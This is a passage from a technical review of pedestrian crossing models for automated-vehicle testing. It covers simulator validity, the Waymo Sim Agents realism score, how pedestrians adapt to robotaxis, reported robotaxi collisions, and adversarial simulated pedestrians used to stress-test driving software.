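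The researchers correlated the share of pedestrians who went first on the street with the share in the simulator across five time gaps. The correlation was 0.938 for the staggered crossing and 0.900 for the ordinary one. These high values don't show that the percentages matched, because any two curves that rise steadily will correlate strongly. The correlation would be 1 even if every percentage on the street were exactly half the simulator's. With only five points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.938 is also wide, running from about 0.3 to nearly 1.

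The clearest mismatch was at a gap of 5 seconds, where fewer pedestrians went first at the staggered crossing than in the simulator. The researchers report that this difference is statistically significant but small, with a Cohen's h (a measure of the distance between two percentages) below 0.35. Statistical significance is hard to reconcile with an h that small. Every pedestrian in the simulator went first at the zebra crossing with a 5-second gap, so an h below 0.35 would put the street figure at about 97% or higher. Even if all 319 street encounters had involved 5-second gaps, a drop from 100% to 97% would not have been significant, so the actual drop was probably larger. The researchers attribute it to sensor errors or unknown influences rather than a real difference in behaviour, but they have no separate evidence for this.

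They could not compare crossing initiation times, because the two sites and the simulator were laid out differently. The comparison would have been useful because late starts made many crossings unsafe in the simulators that Schneider and colleagues compared with a test track. The simulator also could not reproduce the approach to the kerb. On the street, people who approached quickly also crossed quickly and delayed drivers less. A driving policy can use a pedestrian's approach speed before the pedestrian makes any decision at the kerb, but a model calibrated on people who start from standstill contains no information about that speed.

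### Refitting the models and reusing them

The second test used the five models that Kalantari had compared on the simulator data, a logistic regression and four from game theory. Two of the game-theoretic models used payoffs from earlier literature, and two used payoffs that the researchers had devised. For each set of payoffs, one version assumed a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The other assumed that each side gradually builds up a preference while guessing what the other will do. The researchers fitted all five to the street encounters. The thesis gives these AIC values (lower is better):

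| Model | Ordinary zebra | Staggered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payoffs, gradual preference | 116 | 274 | 367 |
| Older payoffs, gradual preference | 112 | 272 | 371 |
| Older payoffs, equilibrium | 130 | 247 | 375 |
| Logistic regression | 120 | 243 | 377 |
| New payoffs, equilibrium | 160 | 289 | 459 |

The model in the top row also performed best on the simulator data, and the one in the bottom row performed worst at every street site. But at the staggered crossing, which most closely matched the simulator, the simple regression had the best AIC. The gaps between the first four models were also smaller than in the simulator, perhaps because the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all street pedestrians but had fitted each pair in the simulator separately.

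Some of the fits look unreliable. Fitting each crossing separately should match the data at least as well as fitting both together with the same parameters. But for the winning model, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 180.4 for the joint fit and 185.9 for the two separate fits combined. The search apparently missed the best parameters for at least one crossing, so the rankings at individual crossings are less reliable than the overall ranking.

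Refitting shows that a model's form suits the street, but not that its simulator parameters do, and a developer who uses a model calibrated in a laboratory relies on those parameters. Kalantari's thesis also tests them, by applying the parameters fitted to each of the 32 simulator pairs to the 562 starting situations on the street and averaging the resulting curves. None of the five models predicted the outcomes well.

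Kalantari gives two possible reasons for the failure. Waiting time strongly influenced who went first in the simulator, but people on the street rarely waited more than 5 seconds, so the test used a waiting time of zero. The simulator parameters also had to cover both a zebra crossing and an unmarked spot, whereas both street sites had zebra crossings. Even if these differences explain the failure, a developer who moves a model from the laboratory to a particular street will face similar ones.

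The evidence therefore supports relative validity, because longer gaps have the same kind of effect in both settings and similar models describe that effect. Absolute validity would require the percentages, delays and walking speeds to match, and several did not.

Even relative validity is established only for one or two pedestrians meeting a car at a zebra crossing. In a group of three or more, one person may step out because another has. People may also judge a lorry differently from a car, as the looming model predicts. The street data included no unmarked crossings like those in the simulator study, so this comparison cannot show whether pedestrians at real unmarked crossings are as reluctant to go first as they were in the simulator.

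### A pedestrian and a driver who learn together

Yueyang Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) also used the Leeds recordings to fit a newer model, which they describe in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*. In Yueyang Wang's earlier work, a simulated pedestrian learned to cross in front of a car that followed a fixed programme. In the newer model, a simulated pedestrian and driver trained together, so each learned to respond to the other.

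The modelled pedestrian and driver both see imperfectly. The pedestrian also chooses where to look, and sees the car less precisely when looking away from it. Changing walking speed requires effort, and a new speed takes effect only with the next step. The driver's acceleration lags behind the intended value. Yueyang Wang and colleagues could not fit the model to individuals because each person appeared only once in the recordings. They instead estimated the average and spread of four traits across the population and drew new individuals from those distributions.

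The data from the staggered crossing contained 311 pedestrians walking in the chosen direction and 49,167 cars in the relevant lane. The researchers kept only encounters between one pedestrian and one car in which both were nearby for at least 6 seconds, which left 34 encounters.

The full model matched the recorded speeds, distances and timing best, with an average negative log-likelihood of 2.42. Without any human limits, it scored 3.57, and a neural network trained to copy the recorded movements scored 3.92. On average, the full model's simulated road users were 2.9 metres from the real ones at any given moment and 5.4 metres from them at the end.

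However, in encounters where the real car had gone first, the model usually let the pedestrian go first. When its driver did go first, the driver was more aggressive than those in the recordings. The rewards may explain part of this, because real drivers evidently weigh delay and failure to yield differently from the model. The model's driver loses 30 points for entering the crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian, but only half a point for each second of delay. Without the discounting of later rewards, waiting a full minute would lose the same 30 points.

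*Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yueyang Wang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the simulated interactions as "closely aligning" with patterns in the street data. That is fair for speeds and braking, but it overstates the match for who goes first. The researchers also fitted and tested the model on the same 34 encounters. When they held back each third of the data in turn, the ranking of the models stayed the same. However, they had cut each encounter into three 2-second pieces, and pieces of one encounter could end up in both the fitting and the test data.

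Outperforming the copying network is also only limited evidence in the model's favor, because 34 encounters are far too few for a method that learns everything from examples.

### Learning from hundreds of thousands of scenes

Copying becomes much more competitive with enough examples. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public competition based on Waymo's driving logs. The training set has 486,995 scenes of about nine seconds each. The training, validation and test scenes all come from 103,354 recorded segments of 20 seconds, or about 574 hours of traffic.

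Data on this scale largely fill the simulator's gaps in people and places. They can include groups, children, lorries and unmarked crossings, and everyone recorded faced real danger. Developers don't have to decide in advance whether pedestrians use looming, distance or time to arrival (TTA), because the model can learn whatever combination predicts their movement. To cover a new city, they can collect logs there instead of recruiting residents for laboratory studies. A learned model can also simulate everyone in a scene at once, whereas the two-agent model handles one pedestrian and one car.

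Montali and colleagues argue that both older alternatives are unrealistic, because replayed road users seem too aggressive and those that follow simple rules give way too readily. A road user trained on logs should fall between the two, yielding about as often as people do.

### How the challenge scores realism

In the challenge described in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each competitor receives a map and one second of recorded movement for up to 128 road users, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. Because the recording shows only one future, the challenge measures how probable that future looks given the 32 simulations. It does this for ten features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road.

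To score one pedestrian's walking speed, for example, the program sorts the speeds from all 32 simulations into bins. If 30% of them fall into the same bin as the real speed at a given moment, the likelihood for that moment is 0.3. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time and converts the average back to a likelihood. It then combines the results for the different measures into a weighted average, in which a higher score is better.

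Even simulations that copy the real movement exactly do not score 1. Suppose a pedestrian stands for four seconds and then walks at a steady speed for four. If all 32 simulations reproduce this exactly, half of the speeds fall into one bin and half into another, so the likelihood is 0.5 at every moment. In an analysis of the challenge in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse found that 32 copies of the real movements scored 0.820 on a cleaned set of scenes, while random movement scored 0.454.

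Log-trained models now come close to that ceiling. Wizwand's *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, a third-party list of results, ranks the model SMART-R1 first with 0.7858, and the 14 entries shown all score between 0.769 and 0.786. A second Wizwand list, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, has a top score of 0.7865. For comparison, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives 0.3985 for road users that keep their speed and direction. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator without learned behaviour, under the slightly different 2024 rules. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

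On Cornelisse's scale, the best models score about nine tenths of the way from random movement to a perfect copy, though the comparison is rough because the scenes differ. Differences of a few thousandths between leading entries are weak evidence of which model behaves more like a person. In Cornelisse's analysis, collisions and leaving the road made up half the score, and the recordings contain many errors in both. About 4.2% of the recorded paths in a sample included a collision, almost always because of a labelling mistake. When Cornelisse copied the real movements but removed all collisions and departures from the road, the score was only 0.72. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) likewise reports that a log-trained model scored higher than one trained mainly by trial and error (0.755 against 0.725), although it collided more often.

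### What the score shows about pedestrians

The overall score combines pedestrians with cars and cyclists, so a model can score well by simulating cars accurately even if its pedestrians are poor. Two of the ten measures, time to collision and running a red light, apply only to vehicles. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduces SMART-R1, gives the weight of linear speed as 0.05. None of the measures directly records which gap a pedestrian accepted or who went first.

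Leaving the road is an especially poor measure for pedestrians. Cornelisse explains that the score records only whether a road user was off the road at least once during a simulation. A pedestrian who starts on the pavement is already off the part of the map where cars can drive. If the challenge applies this definition to pedestrians as written, that pedestrian gets the full score on this measure whether they cross or stay put. The measure accounts for a quarter of the total in Cornelisse's analysis.

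The score also does not account for when things happen. A pedestrian who waits for four seconds and then walks for four has the same distribution of speeds as one who walks for four seconds and then waits for four. If a car arrives after three seconds, the first pedestrian lets it pass and the second steps out in front of it. The speed measure cannot distinguish the two, although the distance and collision measures may pick up some of the difference.

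Competitors simulate only road users who were visible at the end of the first second, which leaves out some of the most dangerous pedestrians, such as a child who later emerges from behind a parked van. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official scoring also favours road users whose recorded movements last long enough to measure reliably. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model's pedestrians cross the road like real people.

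### What recordings cannot supply

Near misses are scarce in recordings. The Leeds cameras produced 562 usable encounters in 14 days, or about 40 a day. If one encounter in 10,000 were a near miss, the same cameras would record one every 250 days on average. Large fleets collect far more data, but their cars are meant to avoid near misses.

Recordings also show which things occur together, but not what causes what. In the Leeds study, for example, pedestrians at the same distance from the car were less likely to go first when it was faster. The coefficients in Kalantari's thesis imply that the odds of the pedestrian going first are 46% lower with a car 40 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second than with one 20 metres away travelling at 5 metres per second, although both have a TTA of 4 seconds.

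This is the opposite of the speed effect in the simulator experiments. The simulators may still be right, because a slow car near a zebra crossing may already be giving way. A model trained on traffic logs would learn that people cross in front of slow cars, which is true in ordinary traffic. But if a driving policy made the car approach slowly without yielding, the model's pedestrians might step out when real people would notice that the car was not stopping.

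The realism score would not expose this error. Waymo requires competitors to keep the simulated road users separate from the automated vehicle's policy, so that someone could later combine them with new driving software. In the scored simulations, however, the vehicle also has to imitate its recorded behaviour. A developer testing new software needs to know how well the simulated pedestrians respond to a vehicle that brakes later, or creeps forward more, than the one in the logs, and the challenge therefore does not measure this.

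### Combining experiments and recordings

Experiments and recordings have nearly opposite weaknesses, and Kalantari and colleagues recommend using both. Experiments can separate causes that vary together in traffic, such as speed, distance and braking, while recordings can show the overall level of caution, the mix of pedestrians and how often each kind of encounter occurs.

One way to do this is to keep the effects measured in the simulator and use recordings to correct the overall level of acceptance. Multiplying the odds of acceptance by a fixed factor brought Schneider and colleagues' headset results close to those from the test track. Researchers could make the same kind of correction but estimate the factor from street data. Because this kind of correction failed for the CAVE, they would need at least some street data on short gaps to check it.

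Yueyang Wang and colleagues' two-agent model takes its assumptions about eyesight and walking from laboratory research and its population averages from recorded traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* takes a similar approach on a larger scale. Its simulated road users learn mostly by interacting with copies of themselves, and a small amount of recorded behaviour keeps them close to human habits. Adding more recordings hardly changed their realism score, so a little human data may be enough to get the general style of movement right. The score barely measures crossing decisions, so it is unclear whether a little data is enough to get those right too.

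Simulator data could also help test log-trained models. Cornelisse wants benchmarks to measure gap acceptance, yielding and negotiation, and Kalantari and colleagues' simulator study recorded 1,279 encounters in which people did all three under known conditions. Researchers could put a log-trained pedestrian and driver into the same virtual street with the same starting gaps, and compare who goes first with what people did in the study. If the model went wrong only at the spot without a zebra crossing, they would know to look for more recordings of people crossing at such places.

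## How people behave around automated vehicles

Most of the crossing data used for pedestrian models came from people who faced scripted cars or human drivers. Automated vehicles may brake and hold their speed differently from both. In principle, a model whose simulated pedestrians respond to a vehicle's movement can account for that difference. It is harder to account for people who meet the same driving software every day, because they can learn how it responds to them and cross differently as a result.

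### Why pedestrians might stop waiting

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) compares crossing the road to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets the pedestrian gives way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A vehicle that always notices and brakes for people removes that risk, so pedestrians can "cross with impunity" (Millard-Ball, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016).

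The payoffs are simple to write down. Suppose that crossing first saves s seconds, that a collision is as bad as losing C seconds, and that the vehicle fails to yield with probability p. Crossing first is then worth

(1 − p)s − pC

which is positive when p is below s/(s + C). If s is 5 and C is a million (about 12 days, a low price for a serious injury), it pays to step out only if the vehicle fails less than once in 200,000 times. A pedestrian who thinks human drivers fail once in 1,000 times will wait. The same pedestrian will step out in front of a vehicle that fails once in a million.

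A gap-acceptance curve fitted to encounters with human drivers therefore reflects what people believe about human drivers. COMMOTIONS is one of the few models that represent such a belief explicitly, because its pedestrian estimates how likely the driver is to yield. In the earlier example, stepping out was worth 0.18 when that chance was 70%, and it would be worth 0.59 at 99%. But the model calculates the chance from the driver's interests and the car's movement so far, so a modeller would have to add memory for previous encounters to affect it.

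A driving policy is difficult to test because it changes how pedestrians behave. Suppose a new policy halves the chance of a collision each time somebody steps out at a short gap. If people notice how readily it yields and step out at short gaps three times as often, collisions rise by half. A simulation in which pedestrians do not adapt would instead show collisions falling by half.

### When the argument fails

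Millard-Ball assumes that the vehicle has room to brake. A car at 30 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.2 seconds at its original speed. Stepping out when the car is less than 1.2 seconds away is therefore dangerous even if the car is designed to yield. But people now refuse many longer gaps that a yielding vehicle could make safe. On the test track in Garching, for instance, people turned down about half of the 3-second gaps.

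Pedestrians also have to recognise the vehicle as automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that they may be unable to do so while automated and human-driven cars share the road. With the numbers above, someone who could not tell them apart should step out only if fewer than about one car in 250 had a human driver. But robotaxis with sensors on the roof are easy to recognise, so this uncertainty protects them much less than it would protect an automated car that looks like any other. Millard-Ball also mentions that cities could keep pedestrians from stepping out by putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly.

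Robotaxis do not always yield to pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that did not stop while he was crossing a San Francisco street. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If so, pedestrians get to go first only if they step out decisively, which could teach them to do so.

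A vehicle's driving policy can change too. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, Waymo has confirmed that it is making its cars more assertive. Pedestrians who have learned to rely on a cautious car may then misjudge the next version, and a pedestrian model fitted to encounters with the old version would be out of date.

### Chicken with a real vehicle

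An automated vehicle could keep its bargaining power by sometimes refusing to yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. A safety operator on board held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times, placing a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion to the vehicle.

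The vehicle's software is based on a game in which the vehicle and the pedestrian repeatedly choose between slow and fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but is never certain to. The vehicle treated a crash as being as bad as losing 100 seconds, while the pedestrians behaved as if it were only as bad as losing 3. Soni and Fox find the pedestrians' value surprisingly small and suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as a collision. The vehicle was also moving so slowly that a collision may not have seemed much of a threat.

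Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. This figure is a poor measure of their boldness, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after one lost. The three emergency stops are more informative, because the pedestrians involved all said they had been testing the safety operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one. Millard-Ball predicts this behaviour from people who know that something will stop the vehicle, though it happened in only three of 540 crossings.

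### Caution on the street

Street recordings mostly suggest the opposite. For *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Argoverse 2, a collection of traffic recordings from six American cities. They extracted 411 conflicts between a pedestrian and the recording car, which carries visible sensors, and 2,404 between a pedestrian and another vehicle. For at least one full second of each conflict, the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide within 5 seconds. The researchers trained a separate pedestrian model on each set and then swapped the models.

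The model trained on ordinary vehicles greatly overestimated walking speeds in encounters with the recording car. Its simulated pedestrians averaged 2.17 metres per second, while the real people averaged 1.08. Real people near ordinary vehicles averaged 1.28, so the difference in human behaviour accounts for only 0.20 metres per second of the error, and the rest came from the model. The model trained on encounters with the recording car was much more accurate with ordinary vehicles, averaging 1.20 against the observed 1.28. The experiment shows that a pedestrian model can fail with an unfamiliar vehicle even when people's behaviour changes only a little.

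It is less clear whether people slowed down because of automation. Pu and colleagues count the recording car as automated because pedestrians may recognise it as such, but that does not establish whether software or a person was driving. They also report that people reacted sooner to this car, based on reaction times calculated from accelerations. Pedestrians near ordinary vehicles had an average acceleration of 2.91 metres per second squared, enough to go from standing to a normal walk in half a second. People do not sustain that acceleration while walking, so tracking errors probably affected the reaction times. In encounters generated by the models, pedestrians yielded to automated vehicles 46% of the time and to ordinary ones 37% of the time, but these figures are not observations of real people.

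*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) describes 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, nine of them involving automated vehicles. In several of the nine, pedestrians slowed as the vehicle entered the junction at a steady speed. The researchers suggest that people took the lack of visible braking as a sign that the vehicle would not yield. An accumulation model with a braking term, such as Pekkanen and colleagues', might reproduce this behavior without any special rule for automated vehicles.

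Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, found tentative evidence that people still respond to the usual cues around automated vehicles. They modelled how people adjusted their walking near these vehicles in the nuScenes recordings, away from junctions. The cues they tested included looming, relative speed and the distance left to walk. Their results suggest that some of these cues may matter, but it is unclear which, and the model predicted people's movements only moderately well.

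Individuals may also differ more than averages show. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), ten people had 224 encounters with an automated vehicle that followed a fixed track through a space shared with pedestrians. Some consistently stopped for it, while others ignored its path even when it gave a warning.

### Separating automation from braking

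Recordings can't easily show whether people respond to the automation itself or to the way the vehicle moves. Experimenters can separate the two by keeping the movement the same and changing only who seems to be driving, for example by hiding a human driver from view.

In July and August 2026, researchers from the technical universities in Chemnitz and Berlin used a shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz to simulate automated, manual and remote driving at several speeds, and asked people to rate each encounter. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, reports that the driving mode had no significant influence on how people experienced the encounter. At higher speeds, people felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient.

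In a second Chemnitz study, researchers varied how the shuttle braked and where it stopped, and both substantially changed people's impressions. Together, the preliminary results suggest that a pedestrian model should accurately reproduce how people respond to braking before it adds a term for automation. But the results are based on ratings, and the announcement gives no sample sizes, so driving mode could have shown no effect simply because there were too few participants.

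People can sound bolder when asked about their intentions than they look in recordings. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites an Australian survey in which 493 people expressed a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, and thought doing so was less risky. A developer who based model parameters on those answers would get bold pedestrians instead of the cautious ones that Pu and colleagues' recordings would produce.

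### Novelty and learning

Both could be right at different times. People may hesitate in front of an unfamiliar vehicle and grow bolder once they are used to it. The Argoverse 2 recordings date from 2023 or earlier, when few pedestrians had much experience of automated vehicles.

In a virtual-reality experiment at Coventry University, published in 2026, 30 people crossed in front of automated cars and lorries over two sessions. The vehicles started 40 or 80 metres away, uphill or downhill, in sun or mist. In the second session, participants set off 31% earlier and looked at the vehicle 59% less. Their skin's sweat responses, a sign of arousal that correlated with perceived risk, were 56% less frequent.

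When someone crosses in front of a vehicle that is 40 metres away, starting sooner leaves a larger margin, so setting off earlier does not mean that people had become willing to take shorter gaps. Looking less is more worrying, because a person who isn't watching cannot react if the vehicle fails to slow.

The experiment also compared people under time pressure with people who were not, which Kalantari and colleagues' study of paired drivers and pedestrians had not done. Those in a hurry decided about 47% faster, walked 30% faster and looked at the vehicle 91% less. Time pressure reduced looking even more than a second session did. Vehicles coming downhill made people more cautious, which none of the crossing models described earlier would predict from speed and distance alone.

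All the vehicles were automated, so the changes between sessions may have little to do with automation. Maruhn's participants, who faced ordinary virtual cars, also became bolder with practice. *‘I did it because…’* (2026) reports interviews in which participants' reasons for their decisions varied between road conditions and between the two groups. A single "experience" parameter applied equally to everybody therefore seems too simple.

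There is some evidence from real streets that people learn from encounters with automated vehicles. Thirty-three people who repeatedly crossed a junction without traffic lights in a commercial robotaxi zone trusted automated vehicles more afterwards. In a Chinese survey of 589 people cited in *Wait or cross?*, those with more trust were more willing to cross. But neither result shows that anybody crossed at a shorter gap in traffic.

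To tell a novelty effect from a lasting change, researchers would have to watch the same crossings for months after a robotaxi service starts and compare how people behave around robotaxis and human-driven cars. If people hesitated around robotaxis at first but later treated both alike, the hesitation would be a novelty effect. If they came to accept shorter gaps only in front of robotaxis, that would be the change Millard-Ball predicts.

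### Collisions without a negotiation

In several documented collisions, the pedestrian does not seem to have considered the automated vehicle. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. She moved quickly between that car and a large SUV stopped in front of it, into the opposite lane, where a Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. She had come from its left and was hit by the front right of the car, so she had almost cleared its path.

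Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) gives Waymo's account that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that the company's model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The comparison favours the car's braking but doesn't assess its approach speed. Braking distance depends on the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds, and 17² − 6² is about 15.9², so a car that braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The speed limit was 25 mph at the crash site and 15 mph in the school zone that ended about 40 feet before it. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opens an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the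 time of day.

To reproduce this encounter, a test pedestrian would have to be child-sized, fast, hidden until the last moment and probably unable to see the approaching car. Current crossing models do not represent such a pedestrian well. Ruofeng Wang and colleagues test their pedestrian's impatience by placing it at the kerb and sending cars past at a gap it refuses at first. Yueyang Wang and colleagues start theirs about 2 metres further back, because real encounters often begin before the kerb, but it still decides by observing the car. If an engineer put either pedestrian behind a parked van without also blocking its view in the simulation, it would still receive the car's position and might wait. Yueyang Wang's model in which pedestrian and driver learn together comes closest, because its pedestrian sees less precisely when looking away, but its data came from people at a marked crossing.

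Pedestrians also break traffic rules. ABC News reported that a robotaxi run by the Chinese company Baidu hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the light in Wuhan in 2024. Baidu told Yicai Global that the person had suddenly run across as the lights turned green and the car began to move. A stationary car has an infinite time to arrival (TTA), so a model based on TTA alone would assign it no risk. CARLA's built-in walker is too cautious instead, because it will not start crossing while the cars have a green light.

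Children getting off a school bus may rely on the law that makes traffic stop for them. Blad (2026) reports that Texas officials found at least 19 incidents in one school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some while pupils were getting on or off. A useful pedestrian model for this situation would step out because the bus has stopped, without checking for a gap in traffic. Kalantari and colleagues measured how much a zebra crossing encourages people to go first, but their volunteers were adults, so the study has no comparable figure for children at a school bus.

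Sometimes a person ends up in an automated vehicle's path without deciding to step into it. In 2023, a human driver hit a woman and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Models of how pedestrians cross the road don't cover these cases. To test for them, a developer needs a simulated person who can fall or lie in the road, and a test of what the vehicle does after contact.

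Crash reports are better for choosing test scenarios than for estimating how common those scenarios are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. Crash reports leave out children who run out from between parked cars and aren't hit. A scripted pedestrian is enough to test whether a car brakes in time, but deciding how slowly the car should pass a line of parked cars requires knowing how often people run out.

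## Simulated tests of driving software against human-like and adversarial pedestrians

Developers who test driving software in simulation can choose how difficult to make the pedestrians, from adversarial ones to human-like ones, which should get into dangerous situations about as rarely as people do. In 2026, groups led by Yueyang Wang in Leeds and Ruofeng Wang at Aalto University in Finland each published closed-loop tests of human-like pedestrians. The Leeds group also tuned a vehicle's braking against its human-like pedestrian and compared the result with tuning against an adversarial one.

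### Pedestrians that try to be hit

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Suicidal Pedestrian*, trained a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator to seek collisions with a vehicle. It learns by trial and error, guided by two reward functions, and can start anywhere within a set distance of the vehicle, so testers don't have to design a scene for it. Yang's master's thesis on the same pedestrian reports that it effectively exposed wrong decisions by two driving algorithms. Both algorithms had learned to drive by imitation from sensor data, according to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's announcement *Generation of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*. The training data for such software may include very few people walking straight at a car, because drivers seldom meet them.

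*Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2023) argues that realistic pedestrians are poor at revealing how a vehicle fails in extreme and unlikely situations. It reports that its own pedestrian, trained to cause collisions, produces more severe collisions and is better at uncovering distinctive failures. This is a good argument when the aim is to find faults, because a pedestrian who behaves normally might need a hundred thousand crossings to encounter the half-second in which the software loses track of somebody, whereas the trained one searches for it.

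However, some collisions are unavoidable. In the earlier example, a car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop. A pedestrian rewarded only for colliding will learn to step out when the car is closer than that. The car can avoid the collision only if it is already driving more slowly. To stop within 3 metres, it would have to slow to 13 km/h whenever it passed someone at the kerb. A developer who keeps adjusting the software until such a pedestrian can no longer cause a collision will therefore make the car very slow.

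One way to avoid this problem is to count only failures that are the vehicle's fault. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, search for risky pedestrian crossings, counting a case as risky only when the vehicle breaks a stated requirement. Their search draws on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's set of rules about safe distances. This method does not count a failure when somebody jumps in front of a car that kept to the rules. It also misses failures caused by rules that are too lax, for example when a car passes a school at a legal speed that is still too fast for the time of day.

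### A jaywalker who turns back

Other adversarial pedestrians follow hand-written rules. One is a jaywalker from a 2022 paper by Muktadir and Whitehead, reprinted in Muktadir's *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads* (2024). The jaywalker is always in one of six states: initialising, waiting, crossing, frozen, survival or finished. Within a state, simulated forces pull it towards its destination or push it away from other road users. It freezes in the road when it panics or drops something. If the car will arrive in about the time the jaywalker needs to cross the lane, the jaywalker enters the survival state and retreats the way it came.

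While waiting, the jaywalker decides whether to go by using a published gap-acceptance curve. With the coefficients that Muktadir gives, the chance of going at a perceived gap of g seconds is

1 / (1 + e^(6.2064 − 0.942g))

so half of all jaywalkers accept a gap of 6.6 seconds. A cautious jaywalker is 20% less likely to go, a risky one is twice as likely, and an extreme one never waits. The perceived gap is the real gap multiplied by a weight, which Muktadir sets to 0.9 because there are no data to calibrate it. The stated purpose is to make gaps look longer than they are and so create risk, but a weight below 1 does the opposite. A real gap of 6.6 seconds looks like 5.9, and the chance of going falls from 50% to 35%.

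In 30 trial runs, the jaywalker sometimes walked up to 20 metres to cover a 12-metre path because it kept turning back. Muktadir describes this behaviour as plausible, but the trials did not compare it with how people behave. The program that would search for the most dangerous settings was planned but not yet built.

Real pedestrians do behave strangely, however. Muktadir's dissertation describes videos of people who caused dangerous situations on real roads. In one, an adult pulls two children across a road on a sled without noticing that they have fallen off in the first lane. One child runs after the adult, who then has to go back into the road for the other. In another, somebody talks to a taxi driver without noticing an approaching car, then jumps out of the way at the last moment. COMMOTIONS would produce neither scene, since it does not include children, sleds or conversations. A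 tester who rejects every simulated pedestrian that looks exaggerated may therefore reject some behaviour that occurs on real roads.

### Difficult but believable

Several researchers have tried to make searches for failures favor believable ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) presents a method that looks for the most likely failure. In its example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the program disturbs the random elements of the scene until the car is in a collision. Suppose one collision requires a hesitation that occurs in 1% of crossings, while another requires three unrelated oddities that each occur in 10%. The three oddities occur together in only 0.1% of crossings, so the search should report the hesitation. The accuracy of the result depends on the probabilities given to the search, and for pedestrians these have to come from some model of how people behave.

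In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let a program add road users to a scene or change their paths, and reward it for making the scene both risky and plausible. A second program, trained on existing data, estimates how likely each scene is, and unlikely scenes lose points. The weakness is that behaviour missing from the data scores low whether people do it rarely or never. A child who runs out between queueing cars might score no better than a pedestrian who chases the vehicle.

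Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, trained a simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver on 336 real conflicts from drone recordings of junctions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle were less than 5 seconds from colliding. Both models then continued learning in the CARLA simulator, with a large penalty for collisions. The simulated pedestrians try to avoid the car, and the danger comes from the situation they are in. The researchers used them to generate 198,157 encounters with right-turning cars, and report that the severity of the conflicts and people's reactions to them matched real data.

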